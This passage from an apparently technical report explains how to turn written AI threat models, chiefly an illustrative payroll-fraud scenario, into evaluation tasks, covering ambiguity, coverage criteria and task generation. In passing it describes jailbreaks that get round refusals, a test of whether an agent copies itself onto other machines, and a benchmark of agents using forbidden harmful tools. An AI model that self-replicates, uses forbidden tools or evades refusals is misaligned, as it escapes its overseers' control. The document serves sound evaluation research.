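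Vague descriptions of the actor affect evaluations more directly. Suppose a threshold refers to people with "introductory biology experience". One evaluator might recruit people who took biology at school, while another recruits people who have spent a year in university teaching laboratories. The two groups would perform differently without AI, so the studies could measure different uplift from the same model. Anthropic's example of an undergraduate science degree narrows the range but still covers both physicists and microbiologists.

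A numerical limit can still be ambiguous. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) allowed the company to deploy a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted queries". *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, points out that xAI did not specify whether the limit applied with or without jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). The same model could easily pass without jailbreaks and fail with them. The result also depends on which queries are on the list and what counts as an answer.

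Even with those details settled, the number would measure how often a model answers rather than how much its answers help. A model that answered four queries out of 100 would pass even if those four covered the step that had been stopping the actor, while one that answered ten with useless text would fail. An actor can also rephrase a question and try again. If each attempt independently has a 4% chance of getting an answer, 20 attempts have a 56% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.96²⁰).

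An answer rate is a reasonable but incomplete check on safeguards. It would be the wrong threshold for a dangerous-capability evaluation, which has to measure what a model can do even if it normally refuses. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) puts vulnerability to jailbreaks and dual-use capabilities in separate categories. A generator given only the 1 in 20 figure could write an unambiguous evaluation that measures the wrong property.

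### Eight versions of the payroll fraud

Three phrases in the payroll text have at least two reasonable readings each, and each reading leads to a different task.

| Phrase | Narrower reading | Broader reading |
|---|---|---|
| "no technical staff" | Nobody can set up an AI agent, so the target model can only give advice | Nobody is a specialist, but someone can set up an agent that acts for the group |
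| "convincing" | The clerk still makes the change after the company's usual checks | The clerk believes the message on reading it |
| "trying again" | The group sends one more request | The group sends as many requests as it needs |

The choices are independent, so the text describes 2 × 2 × 2 = 2³ = 8 different specifications.

Two of these tasks differ only in how they interpret "convincing". In the broader interpretation, a simulated clerk decides from the message alone. In the narrower one, the clerk phones the employee on the number in the company's records before changing anything. A target model that writes flawless messages but cannot affect the phone call will succeed at the first task and fail the second. A developer would take the first result as evidence of danger and the second as reassurance. Both tasks match the threat model, so a reviewer who compared either one with it would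 find no mistake.

"Trying again" can also change a result, depending on how many attempts it means. At the 20% acceptance rate used earlier for the loop in the attack graph, two attempts give a 36% chance of success and ten give 89%. An evaluator who counts the capability as present at 50% would therefore conclude that it is absent if two attempts are allowed and present if ten are.

Ten ambiguous phrases with two readings each would give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible specifications, but choosing one would take only ten decisions. Most of the work is noticing which phrases are ambiguous.

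### Whether language models ask or guess

People who write tests by hand also leave decisions unmade. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, found underspecified instructions in 29 of the 113 tasks in a benchmark called DeepSWE, even though DeepSWE's developers had written the instructions from scratch and reviewed them. The audit counted a task if its instructions left out a requirement and most models that otherwise solved the task missed it.

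The worry is that language models make such choices more often and leave no trace of them. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026) reports an experiment close to a generator's situation, because the models had to write tests. It used 40 small programming tasks that each left one question open, such as whether a function for the volume of a sphere should reject a negative radius. Each task had two reference programs intended to differ only in their answer to that question. Three models wrote 600 sets of tests, and 42.7% of the sets contained no test that passed on one program and failed on the other, so running them would not show which reading a program followed.

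Mitsui gave a model the requirement, tests and program together and asked where the program might depart from the user's intent. The model identified the question left open by the requirement in only 4 of 30 reviews. When it reviewed the requirement instead, it identified the question in all 30, but it typically listed seven open points, most of them about something else. The model could therefore find the ambiguity when directed to look for it, though someone would have to sort through a longer list.

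Models that can ask clarifying questions usually don't. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) is a set of programming problems from which annotators deleted information, recording for each gap the key question that would recover it. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the benchmark's 419 incomplete problems to test four models that could either ask a question or write the program. GPT-5.5 asked 15% of the key questions, and the four models averaged 19%. The questions GPT-5.5 did ask were fairly good, and 59% matched a key question. *ClarEval* (2026) likewise lists silently assuming a meaning as the most common failure when the model has only one turn. It also describes models that ask questions too general to be useful or invent a constraint.

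Explicit instructions make a large difference. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted 100 real freelance software jobs and told agents to clarify the important details with a simulated client before starting work. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the jobs with no contact with the client, 49% after asking questions, and 75% when given the full requirements from the start. Nine models scored between 72% and 87.5% on a separate test of whether they had understood the requirements. Depending on the model, they still misunderstood 3% to 6% of the requirements that the client had fully explained.

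So language models guess silently by default, but this isn't a fixed limit on what they can do. Much of the harm comes from running a generator unattended, with nobody to answer questions. The simulated client also had a complete set of answers, which a threat model's author may lack.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

If an evaluator runs the generator ten times on the same text and all ten tasks agree, the text may still be ambiguous. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) tested this with programming problems. One problem asks for the largest value in a list that mixes numbers with text. The problem's author wanted the largest whole number, but every sample from Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly returned the largest number of any kind.

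They found the same pattern across deliberately ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory versions of a standard set of problems. When they drew ten samples from one model, all ten behaved the same way on 50% to 73% of the problems, depending on the model and the kind of defect. They also simulated a system that asks the user a question only when its samples disagree. Across five sets of unclear problems, it gave a wrong program without asking in 11% to 50% of cases. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may behave differently.

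Simple probability explains part of the result. If a model would choose a different reading with probability *ε* each time, the chance that *k* independent samples all miss it is (1 − *ε*)ᵏ. Setting this chance to 5% gives

*k* = log 0.05 / log(1 − *ε*)

For ten samples, *ε* is about 26%, so if all ten tasks match, we can rule out with 95% confidence only alternative readings that the model would use more often than that. Ruling out anything above 1% takes about 300 samples. If the model never uses the reading that the author had in mind, no number of samples will reveal it.

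Using different models helps reveal ambiguity. Mitsui cites a study called Orchid in which two programs from the same model behaved differently on 28% of inputs when the task was ambiguous, compared with 57% for programs from different models (which can still share errors). The form of the output may matter too. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) translated 64 requirements for a dialysis machine into formal logic five times each, and 12 of them had more than one meaning across the translations. After the system clarified the wording, none did. Its readings had become consistent, but they could still differ from what the requirements were intended to mean. For a threat model, comparing attack graphs may reveal disagreements that comparing finished tasks would miss, because two tasks can look alike even if one graph contains a route that the other lacks.

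Disagreement doesn't prove ambiguity either. Fang and colleagues point out that two programs may differ because one has a bug. When they tested an earlier method that asks questions wherever samples disagree, only 17% of its questions matched a key question.

### A procedure for settling open points

No published method handles all of this. Folorunsho and Reza (2026), in *AI-Driven Test Case Generation from Natural Language Requirements*, reviewed 26 studies and found none that met all six of their criteria, which include handling ambiguity and keeping tests traceable to the text. The separate pieces do fit together into a workable procedure:

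1. Ask a language model to list everything that the threat model leaves open, and add the phrases that a smell detector flags.
2. Collect independent readings from several models and a few people, none of whom see each other's answers.
3. For each open point, write two versions of a task that differ only in that point, and run the same attempts through both. Give priority to points that change the result.
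4. Show the threat model's author a concrete case with the two results, and ask which one is right.
5. Record the point, the case, the decision and how far the decision extends, then check later tasks against the record.

The readers in the second step should differ in what they know. *A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities* (2026) simulates readers with different levels of expertise. For the payroll fraud, one reader could be a payroll manager and another a fraud investigator. The manager would be more likely to wonder whether the clerk phones the employee.

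The third step spares the author dozens of questions that make no difference. Mitsui uses a version of it, as do Fang and colleagues. In the payroll example, the author would see a case in which the message is flawless but the clerk phones the employee, who denies having sent it, and would then decide whether the request was "convincing". *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) mentions getting the person's judgement before revealing the agent's recommendation. That seems wise here, since an author who sees the model's interpretation first may simply accept it.

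The evidence for these steps is encouraging but comes from small programs. Mitsui's method produced a usable contrast for 34 of the 40 open questions with one model and 36 with another. With Fang and colleagues' method, models asked only 38% of the key questions on average, though this was twice their rate without it. A program takes seconds to run, whereas an agent task in a simulated company can take hours and end differently each time, so an evaluator would need several runs of each version to tell a real difference from chance. Two tasks that give the same result with today's target model may also give different results with a stronger one, so the points that made no difference should stay on the list.

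Recording decisions seems to work well. When Mitsui gave models a recorded decision together with its concrete case, all 210 resulting programs followed the decision in that case. Written rules that stated their scope did just as well. Every failure with written rules came from a model's own interpretation of the rule's scope. A note that "convincing" means "passes the usual checks" would leave room for the same problem because it does not list the checks.

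Sometimes the author won't know the answer. Asking companies could settle whether payroll clerks phone employees before changing bank details. Other questions are harder to settle. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* acknowledges that the company's capability assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about the pathways to a biological weapon. If the author picks one reading anyway, the record will look more certain than the author is. It is better to mark the point as unresolved, keep both versions of the task and report their results separately.

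## Choosing what the tasks must cover

Even after the payroll text's author has settled every open point, the generator still has to choose which tasks to write, because the loop for refused requests gives the attack graph unlimited routes. Test engineers use a coverage criterion, a rule for which parts of a specification or attack graph the tests must exercise. The generator can stop once its tasks meet the criterion, and a reviewer can use it to see what the tasks leave out.

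### Criteria based on the attack graph

*Overview of Test Coverage Criteria for Test Case Generation* (Rechtberger, Bures and Ahmed, 2022) compares 14 criteria for diagrams of states and the transitions, or steps, between them. The table applies the most useful ones to the payroll graph, whose states are start (A), clerk identified (B), login obtained (C), bank account changed (D) and money withdrawn (E). Every task sequence runs from A to E.

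| Criterion | What the sequences must include | Sequences needed |
|---|---|---|
| State coverage | Every state | 1 |
| Transition coverage | Every step | 2 |
| Prime-path coverage | Every loop, and every route that repeats no state and cannot be extended | 3 |
| Transition-pair coverage | Every two steps that can directly follow each other | 4 |
| All-path coverage | Every route | Unlimited |

The single sequence A-B-C-D-E visits all five states, but the group in it never sends a forged request. Adding A-B-B-D-E covers the two missing steps, the refused request and the accepted one. The two sequences still leave out plausible cases where the group succeeds with its first request or turns to the login after a refusal.

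Transition-pair coverage includes both cases. The graph has nine pairs: A-B-B, A-B-C, A-B-D, B-B-B, B-B-C, B-B-D, B-C-D, B-D-E and C-D-E. Four of them end as the group leaves B (A-B-C, A-B-D, B-B-C and B-B-D). A sequence can leave B only once, so at least four sequences are necessary, and these four are enough:

- A-B-C-D-E
- A-B-D-E
- A-B-B-C-D-E
- A-B-B-B-D-E

The pair B-B-C is worth testing because a clerk who has just refused a suspicious request may guard the login more carefully. A task on the login alone would miss that effect.

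Any set of tests that covers all paths also satisfies the other criteria in the table. Transition-pair coverage implies transition coverage, which implies state coverage, and neither implication holds in reverse. Prime-path coverage also implies transition coverage, but prime-path and transition-pair coverage do not imply each other. In the payroll graph, for example, three sequences can cover every prime path but miss the transition pairs B-B-B and B-B-C. A graph with three successive two-option choices has eight routes, but four sequences can cover every pair of neighbouring options and leave the other four routes untested.

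A threat model's author can also list the routes to test, such as those from real cases. This doesn't guarantee any coverage of the rest of the graph, but it is a good way to include a route the author already knows to be dangerous.

### Criteria based on the text and the setting

Requirement coverage means testing every statement in the written specification at least once. Whalen, Rajan and colleagues, in *Coverage Metrics for Requirements-Based Testing*, proposed measuring it directly, because testers usually inferred it from how much of the program their tests ran. No graph criterion guarantees requirement coverage. In the payroll text, the group withdraws the money "quickly", but the graph contains no times, so a task could cover the step D→E while giving the target model a week. Requirement coverage doesn't guarantee transition-pair coverage either, because the text never mentions trying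 the login after a refusal.

The circumstances of an attack can vary too. Suppose the company can be small, medium or large, and the request can arrive by email, chat or letter. The target model can advise the group or act as its agent, and the clerk can either just read the request or also phone the employee. These four factors have 36 combinations (3 × 3 × 2 × 2). Pairwise coverage requires each pair of values from different factors to appear together in at least one task. Nine tasks are enough, and fewer would not be, because company size and channel alone form nine pairs.

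| Task | Company | Channel | Target model's role | Clerk's check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small | Email | Adviser | Reads only |
| 2 | Small | Chat | Agent | Phones |
| 3 | Small | Letter | Agent | Phones |
| 4 | Medium | Email | Agent | Phones |
| 5 | Medium | Chat | Agent | Reads only |
| 6 | Medium | Letter | Adviser | Phones |
| 7 | Large | Email | Agent | Phones |
| 8 | Large | Chat | Adviser | Phones |
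| 9 | Large | Letter | Agent | Reads only |

Testing all 36 combinations would guarantee pairwise coverage, which ensures that every value appears at least once. Pairwise coverage is independent of the graph criteria, so an evaluator can combine them. Running the four transition-pair sequences in these nine settings takes 36 tasks, compared with 144 in all 36 settings.

The nine tasks contain only 34 of the 60 possible combinations of three values. Software engineers often accept such gaps because many faults depend on just one or two settings. This assumption is less safe for a threat model, because an attacker can choose the circumstances. A sensible fraudster would look for a small company whose clerk only reads the request, and would use the model as an agent if possible. In the table, that kind of company and clerk appear together only in task 1, where the model is an adviser. An evaluator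 should therefore add by hand the cases that most favour the attacker.

### Testing steps separately or as a whole chain

The sequence A-B-C-D-E has four steps. An evaluator can test each one separately from a prepared starting point, or ask the target model to do all four in a row. If the model succeeds at each step 90% of the time and the steps are independent, its chance of completing the sequence is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. To complete the sequence half the time, it would need to succeed at each step about 84% of the time.

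Steps are often not independent, so the true completion rate could be anywhere between 60% and 90%. It is 90% if the same well-run companies cause the failures at every step, and 60% if the failures never coincide, because each step then removes a different 10% of companies. The range is wider for a weaker model. At 50% per step, multiplying the success rates gives about 6%, but the true figure could be anything from 0 to 50%.

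Even these ranges assume that each step is as hard in the chain as it was alone. When evaluators test the login step separately, they supply the right clerk. In the chain, the model may have identified the wrong clerk, or it may run out of tokens before the end, and either problem can push its success rate below the range. Retrying can also push the rate above the range. If the model notices its failures and gets a second independent try at each step, its success rate rises from 90% to 99% per step and to 96% for the whole chain.

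Whole-chain tasks measure the result directly, but they provide little evidence about the later steps when a model fails early. If it finds the right clerk in only one run out of ten, the other nine runs provide no evidence about its ability to obtain a login. It makes sense to test the steps separately to find where the model fails, and to run a smaller number of whole chains to check the estimate obtained by multiplying the steps' success rates.

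Many evaluations test only part of a pathway to harm. The three tasks in *ABC-Bench*, for example, do not cover every step of its pathway. A model cannot complete the whole pathway more often than it completes the tested part, so scores on the tested steps can give an upper limit on its success rate for the whole pathway. That limit may be far too high if the main obstacle is at an untested step.

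A task can also be written for a step but fail to test it. On one of the three *ABC-Bench* tasks, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 refused every sample. A checklist would mark that step as covered for all three models, although their refusals don't show whether they have the capability.

### Why full coverage can still mean weak tests

Software engineers have studied how tests can satisfy a coverage criterion but still be poor at finding faults. Heimdahl, George and Weber (2004), in *Specification Test Coverage Adequacy Criteria = Specification Test Generation Inadequacy Criteria?*, generated tests for a flight-guidance system, which computes an aircraft's pitch and roll commands. For each state they wanted to cover, they gave a search program the false claim that the system could never reach it. The program searched for a run that disproved the claim, and they used that run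 as a test. They did the same for transitions and for decisions (the yes-or-no conditions in the specification, each of which had to come out both true and false).

They then made 100 copies of the specification and planted one fault in each, modelled on faults that engineers had removed from the real one. State-coverage tests exposed 32 of the faults, transition-coverage tests 58 and decision-coverage tests 56. Random tests that used the same amount of computation exposed 66.

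The generated tests averaged little more than one step. The aircraft has two guidance systems, one of which is a spare that copies its state from the other. The search program found the shortest route to each state, usually by making the system under test the spare and commanding it into that state directly. These tests bypassed the logic that contained the faults. When Heimdahl and colleagues blocked the shortcut, the state-coverage tests exposed 46 faults and the transition-coverage tests 59, still fewer than the random tests did. The researchers studied only one system and did not check how many of the planted faults changed its behaviour.

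A generator could take a similar shortcut with the payroll graph. If it is told only to cover the step C→D, it could write a task in which the payroll system is already open and one button changes the bank details. Almost any model would pass, so evaluators would learn very little about the threat.

A larger study suggests that the outcome depends on the system. *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation* (Gay, Staats and colleagues, 2015) compared tests generated for four coverage criteria with random tests of the same total length. The seven systems tested came from aircraft, a space shuttle and a medical pump, and each had 250 planted faults. On one cockpit display system, decision-coverage tests found 13.1% of the faults and random tests found 32.2%. On the shuttle's docking software, decision-coverage tests found 20.1% and random tests found 2%.

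Gay and colleagues attribute the difference to the systems' structure. In the aircraft systems, almost any input leads quickly to most states. Much of the docking software runs only after a specific series of events, which random inputs rarely produce. A threat model with several dependent steps looks more like the docking software, so a generator without a criterion would probably neglect the later steps.

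They also found that coverage worked better as a check on existing tests than as a target for new ones. When they generated random tests and kept those that added coverage, the selected tests found up to 13% more faults than other random tests of the same total length. They also tried a stricter criterion, requiring each condition to affect an output the tester can see. On the cockpit display system, tests generated for this criterion found 90.5% of the faults, compared with 83.5% for random tests of the same length. The equivalent for an attack graph would be to count a step as covered only if its result affects whether the group gets the money.

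### The dispute over coverage and the number of tests

Coverage may also look useful only because larger test sets have higher coverage. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) examined this with five Java programs of up to 724,000 lines. They drew 31,000 random sets of fixed sizes, such as 10, 30 or 100 tests, from the developers' tests and measured each set's coverage and how many planted faults it detected. Among sets of the same size, the correlation between the two was low to moderate, and stricter kinds of coverage predicted fault detection no better than simple ones. They concluded that coverage is good for finding the under-tested parts of a program but should not be a target.

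Gopinath and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014). They compared 250 Java projects, each with its own set of tests, rather than many sets for one program. The share of a program's statements that the tests ran strongly predicted how many planted faults they detected, and adding the number of tests did not improve the prediction.

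In a later joint reply, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), researchers from both sides argue that holding the number of tests fixed is a mistake. Developers often write one test for each function or use, so a test set grows because it covers more. Large sets with low coverage and small sets with high coverage rarely occur in practice. For 231 real faults, Chen and colleagues selected tests one at a time, keeping only those that added coverage. As coverage rose, so did the number of tests and the chance of detecting the fault.

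This reply is convincing when people write tests to fill gaps in coverage. It applies less well to a generator, which can produce a thousand tasks as easily as ten, because the extra tasks may not cover anything new.

Pretschner and colleagues, who tested the car network controller, provide evidence for a different way to choose tests. Their engineers wrote down questions they wanted to answer, such as how the controller reacts if a device doesn't respond, and refined seven of these into 33 precise test purposes. A program then picked random runs of the formal description that matched these purposes.

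| How they chose the tests | Tests | Errors found, out of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| By program, to match the 33 purposes | 165 or 330 per set | About 20 per set |
| By hand, using the formal description | 105 | 18 |
| At random from the formal description | 600 | 15 |
| At random without the description | 450 | 8 |

Test sets that covered more of the formal description generally found more errors (the correlation was 0.84, with one of the two quantities on a logarithmic scale). Among sets with high coverage, however, those that covered more did not reliably find more errors. Random testing did much worse here than on the flight-guidance system, perhaps because the controller's errors took longer to reach. Tests of the controller had 8 to 25 steps.

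A test purpose for the payroll fraud could be "find out what the target model does when the clerk refuses its first request". A generator can take fewer shortcuts with this purpose than with "cover B→B", because a task that satisfies it has to include a refusal and a chance for the model to respond.

### What coverage of a threat model can mean

A coverage criterion for AI tasks needs a minimum number of attempts as well as a list of steps, because a target model may succeed at a step on one attempt and fail on the next. One run can be enough to test how a program handles a step, since a program usually does the same thing each time. If a model succeeds 30% of the time, a single attempt has a 70% chance of producing a false negative. It takes nine attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, and 29 attempts if the success rate is 10%.

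Some steps deserve more attempts than others. In *Coverage Criteria for Model-Based Testing using Property Patterns*, Cabrera Castillos, Dadeau and Julliand (2014) object that transition and transition-pair coverage treat every transition as equally important. They start instead from an important property, such as the rule that users of a cinema website must log in before buying a ticket. Their criteria concentrate on the transitions the property names, which here are logging in, buying and logging out.

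The bottlenecks in a threat model could serve the same purpose. Suppose an evaluator can run 60 attempts across the six payroll steps. If each step gets ten attempts, a success rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 16 percentage points. Giving 35 attempts to the forged request and five to each of the other steps reduces the error for the forged request to about 8 points. The other estimates become rougher, which matters less if those steps are easy.

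Coverage percentages also depend on how finely the author divides the threat. If an evaluation tests three of the six payroll steps, its coverage is 50%. If the author splits the untested withdrawal step into four, coverage falls to three out of nine, or 33%, although neither the threat nor the tasks have changed. Gay and colleagues describe the same problem in software, where rewriting a program can change how many tests a criterion requires. Naming the untested steps is more informative than reporting a percentage.

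No criterion of this kind can reveal a route that is missing from the written threat model. The medical pump in Gay and colleagues' study had ten real faults, most of them omissions, such as a feature the developers forgot or a case the specification left open. Code coverage cannot detect missing code. Similarly, tasks could cover all nine transition pairs in the payroll graph without testing whether the group can add a fictitious employee to the payroll, because the graph has no such step.

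Whole-chain tasks can help here if the instructions give only the starting point and the goal. The target model then chooses its own route, and a grader that checks only whether the money arrived would accept a route that nobody had listed. However, the model can use only what the simulated company includes. If its builders left out the screen for adding employees, the model cannot find a route that uses it. Comparing the runs with the attack graph could still reveal a few steps missing from the graph, with little extra work.

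### Drift towards what is easy to grade

Some steps are much easier to grade than others. In the payroll fraud, a program can check whether a login works, but deciding whether a forged request is convincing takes a person, a judge or a realistic simulation of the clerk. An evaluator in a hurry would end up with many tasks about logins and few about forged requests, even if the forged request is the bottleneck.

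*DRYLAB-Bench*, from October 2026, shows how grading can determine what an evaluation covers. It keeps a scenario only if public databases already contained high-quality measurements for scoring the answers. The 30 scenarios that remain cover all eight of its risk categories, but very unevenly.

| Risk category | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Immune evasion or failure of medical countermeasures | 6 |
| Drug resistance | 6 |
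| Cancer-related changes | 5 |
| Infectivity or host range | 4 |
| Metabolic harm | 4 |
| Toxicity | 2 |
| Environmental tolerance | 2 |
| Agriculture and ecosystems | 1 |

Category coverage would be 100%, although the agricultural category has only one scenario. The overall score weights every scenario equally, so the two largest categories each count six times as much as agriculture. This weighting probably reflects which experiments biologists had already published more than the relative danger of each category. The scenarios also omit every step of an attack except one kind of design work, because that is what the databases cover.

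The rule made sense because, with 187,695 existing laboratory measurements, the evaluation needs no judge and nobody has to make anything dangerous to check an answer. But the measurements did not cover everything the target models proposed. When models could use tools over several rounds, an average of 83.9% of their designs had a measurement, and software estimated the scores of the rest.

Evaluators can keep the advantages of objective grading and still show which steps it leaves out. They should list the steps to cover before looking for graders, and keep a step on the list even if it has no grader. If a program can grade only four of the six payroll steps, the evaluation covers four out of six, because the two ungraded steps still count.

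### Coverage when a language model writes the tasks

A language model can write hundreds of payroll tasks that differ only in the names, the dates and the wording of the request, but an evaluator may learn little more from a hundred of these than from one. Inozemtseva and Holmes observed that more tests generally find more faults, but they were counting tests that developers had written for different purposes.

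Survey statisticians have a formula for a similar problem. If *n* tasks come in families of *m* near-duplicates, and the results within a family have a correlation of *ρ*, the tasks contain as much information as

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. For 100 tasks in families of ten with a correlation of 0.5, this gives about 18. The standard error of a 50% success rate is then about 12 percentage points, not the 5 points that 100 independent tasks would give. An evaluator who overlooked the duplicates would be far too confident in the result.

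Near-duplicates also crowd out rare steps. If a generator picks its own topics and writes about obtaining a login 2% of the time, 100 tasks have a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of including none on that step. Giving the generator a quota of tasks for each step avoids this. A simple criterion such as transition coverage is useful for setting these quotas, though it guarantees little about the quality of each task.

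Quotas require a graph, but a generator may have only the text. Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, published in July, propose a way to measure which sentences of a written task description the tests cover. Their program splits the description into requirements. A language model then reads the whole description with one test and judges whether the test follows from it, and the program records how surprised the model is by the answer "yes" (a low probability means high surprise). Next, the program makes the model pay more attention to a single requirement, by changing the weights that determine how much each word influences the others, and measures the surprise again. A requirement *R*ᵢ counts as covered by a test *T* if

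*H*(*T* | *R*ᵢ emphasised) − *H*(*T* | whole description) < *τ*

where *H* is the surprise and *τ* is a threshold at or below zero. The idea is that extra attention to a relevant requirement makes a test less surprising, while attention to an irrelevant one does not. The coverage score is the share of requirements that at least one test covers.

One example is a function that should average the whole numbers from *n* to *m*, round the result and convert it to binary, but return −1 if *n* is greater than *m*. If the programmer forgets the last requirement, two ordinary tests still reach full code coverage by running every line, so a test with *n* greater than *m* seems redundant. Measuring coverage against the description shows that this requirement is untested. The method can therefore reveal omissions in a program, but not in the description itself.

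Tambon and colleagues tried the measure on two sets of programming problems. They took 156 faulty programs that an initial set of tests had failed to catch and asked GPT-4.1-nano, a small language model, to write more tests. The model received either the faulty program with the uncovered lines marked or the description with the uncovered requirements marked.

| Guidance | Faults detected, HumanEval+ | Faults detected, LiveCodeBench |
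|---|---|---|
| Uncovered lines of code | 18.2% | 23.5% |
| Uncovered requirements | 48.9% | 57.4% |

Better coverage explains only part of this difference. To detect a fault, a test has to make the faulty program behave differently from a correct one and state the right expected answer. On HumanEval+, the tests guided by code made the programs behave differently for 61% of the faults, and those guided by the description did so for 92%, a smaller gap than in the table. The rest of the difference came from wrong expected answers, perhaps because the model looking at a faulty program copied its mistakes.

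No one has tested the measure on threat models, and it may work less well on them. In a separate analysis, coverage of the description was less closely linked to coverage of the code on LiveCodeBench, where problems are often told as stories, which makes it harder to match tests to requirements. Threat models are also mostly narrative. The method needs access to a language model's internal weights, which rules out closed models, and Tambon and colleagues used fairly small open ones. It uses only the text of a test, so a payroll task that mentions a refusal could count as covering "trying again" even if the simulated clerk always accepts the first request. An evaluator could use the measure to find sentences in the threat model that no task addresses, but would still need to look at the runs to see what the tasks test.

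## Generating the tasks

Once an evaluator has chosen a coverage criterion, the generator has to find sequences of steps that meet it and turn each sequence into a task that a target model can attempt. Ordinary algorithms are good at finding the sequences. A language model helps most with building the tasks, which involves far more writing.

### Finding sequences in the graph

The simplest algorithm walks the graph from the start and keeps a list of uncovered steps. At each state it takes an uncovered step if there is one, and otherwise heads for the nearest one. In the payroll graph, the first walk goes from the start (A) to the identified clerk (B), where there are three uncovered steps. The program might take the refused request (B→B) first, then obtain the login (C), change the bank account (D) and withdraw the money (E). This walk, A-B-B-C-D-E, covers five of the six steps. A second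 walk, A-B-D-E, covers the accepted request (B→D), which empties the list, so the program stops. For transition-pair coverage, the program would keep a list of pairs instead.

This kind of walk follows the arrows and ignores any conditions attached to them. Suppose that, in the threat model, the clerk alerts the security team after three refusals and nobody can obtain the login after an alert. The arrows still allow A-B-B-B-B-C, so the program could produce a sequence that the threat model rules out.

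A model checker takes conditions into account. Heimdahl and colleagues used this kind of search program to generate their flight-guidance tests. Engineers normally use one to show that a design is safe, but if they give it a claim they expect to be false, the sequence of steps that refutes the claim can serve as a test.

For the pair B-B-C, the evaluator would claim that the group never has a request refused, obtains the login straight afterwards and eventually withdraws the money. In the notation of temporal logic, the claim is

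¬F(*s* = B ∧ X(*s* = B) ∧ XX(*s* = C ∧ F(*s* = E)))

where *s* is the current state, F means "now or at some later point", X means "at the next step", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The model checker refutes the claim with the run A-B-B-C-D-E. If the evaluator then claims that the group never obtains the login after three refusals, the checker finds no counterexample, because the author's new rule makes the claim true. The generator doesn't need a task for that case, although a reviewer might ask whether real security teams react so reliably.

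Many model checkers return the shortest counterexample, so a loosely worded claim tends to produce a path that skips steps, as it did in the flight-guidance tests. The claim "the group never changes the bank account" would produce A-B-D, which skips both the refusal and the login.

The search also grows quickly. If the description includes ten yes-or-no facts about the company, the five payroll states become up to 5 × 2¹⁰, or 5,120. Pretschner and colleagues reduced this problem for the car controller by searching with sets of values instead of single values and skipping any set contained in one the program had already visited. They still had to stop searches after a fixed time and adjust parts of the search program by hand.

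### From a sequence to a working task

A target model cannot attempt "A-B-B-C-D-E" until someone builds a company where it can take place. The car engineers faced a smaller version of this problem, and Pretschner and colleagues wrote a program to solve it. Their formal description grouped error codes that the controller handles identically, so the program picked one real code from each group. For each expired-timer event in the description, the program inserted a wait of the right length. It also turned an expected list of items into a check that accepted the items in any order.

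These translations follow fixed rules, but there is no fixed rule for "the group obtains the clerk's login". For the whole sequence, a generator would have to write:

- a staff directory in which several people could plausibly be the payroll clerk
- mailboxes with enough ordinary messages to make the search realistic
- a simulated clerk who refuses the first request and remembers it
- at least one realistic way to obtain the login
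- a payroll system in which a change of bank details takes effect
- instructions that state the goal, the tools and the limits

Writing a fictional company for one task could take a person days. A language model can draft it in minutes, including the code, and can write a different one for the next task.

It helps to split the work into stages. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 sources, distinguishes a test design from a test that runs. One industrial system it describes first turns a description of what a user wants into a scenario, then turns the scenario and the actual web page's code into a script. Only the second stage needs the page's code. Similarly, a generator should have access to the finished company before it writes the instructions, or it may direct the target model to open a mailbox that does not exist. Separate stages also let a reviewer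 find out which one introduced a mistake.

The generator has to make some decisions that the attack graph doesn't cover, such as how much to tell the target model. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gives two versions of the instructions for a hacking challenge. The harder version mentions only a file and a server. The easier one adds that the server accepts only input on an approved list, and tells the model to find a way to use that list. The lab used the harder kind throughout its hacking tests. The choice should depend on the actor in the threat model, because a team with a security specialist could supply the hint but a group with no technical staff could not.

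The same abstract step can also be harder for some target models than for others. Shanghai AI Lab tested whether an AI agent would copy itself onto other machines when its service became overloaded. A model with downloadable weights had to copy large weight files, so it needed more steps than a model that runs on its developer's servers. The lab acknowledges that this may bias the comparison between the two kinds of model.

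Another decision is whether anyone in the simulated company tries to stop the attack. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an AI attacker on simulated networks with and without an AI defender. On two networks, with 6 and 30 machines, the attacker captured every target without a defender and none against the most effective defence. A payroll task in which nobody notices an unusual login could therefore make a model look far more dangerous than it would be against an alert company.

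One argument for active defenders is that attack and defence improve together as AI models improve, which keeps the tests from saturating. This is a drawback when testing for a capability threshold, because if the defender improves as fast as the attacker, the score stays level while the attacker's ability rises. To compare successive target models, an evaluator should keep the defender fixed.

### A full pipeline, from seed to reviewed task

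*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how to generate agent tasks from a structured description of a threat. The benchmark tests whether an AI agent will use a forbidden, harmful tool to finish its work. In its threat model, the actor is the agent itself, which has no malicious aim but may take a harmful shortcut when the permitted method fails.

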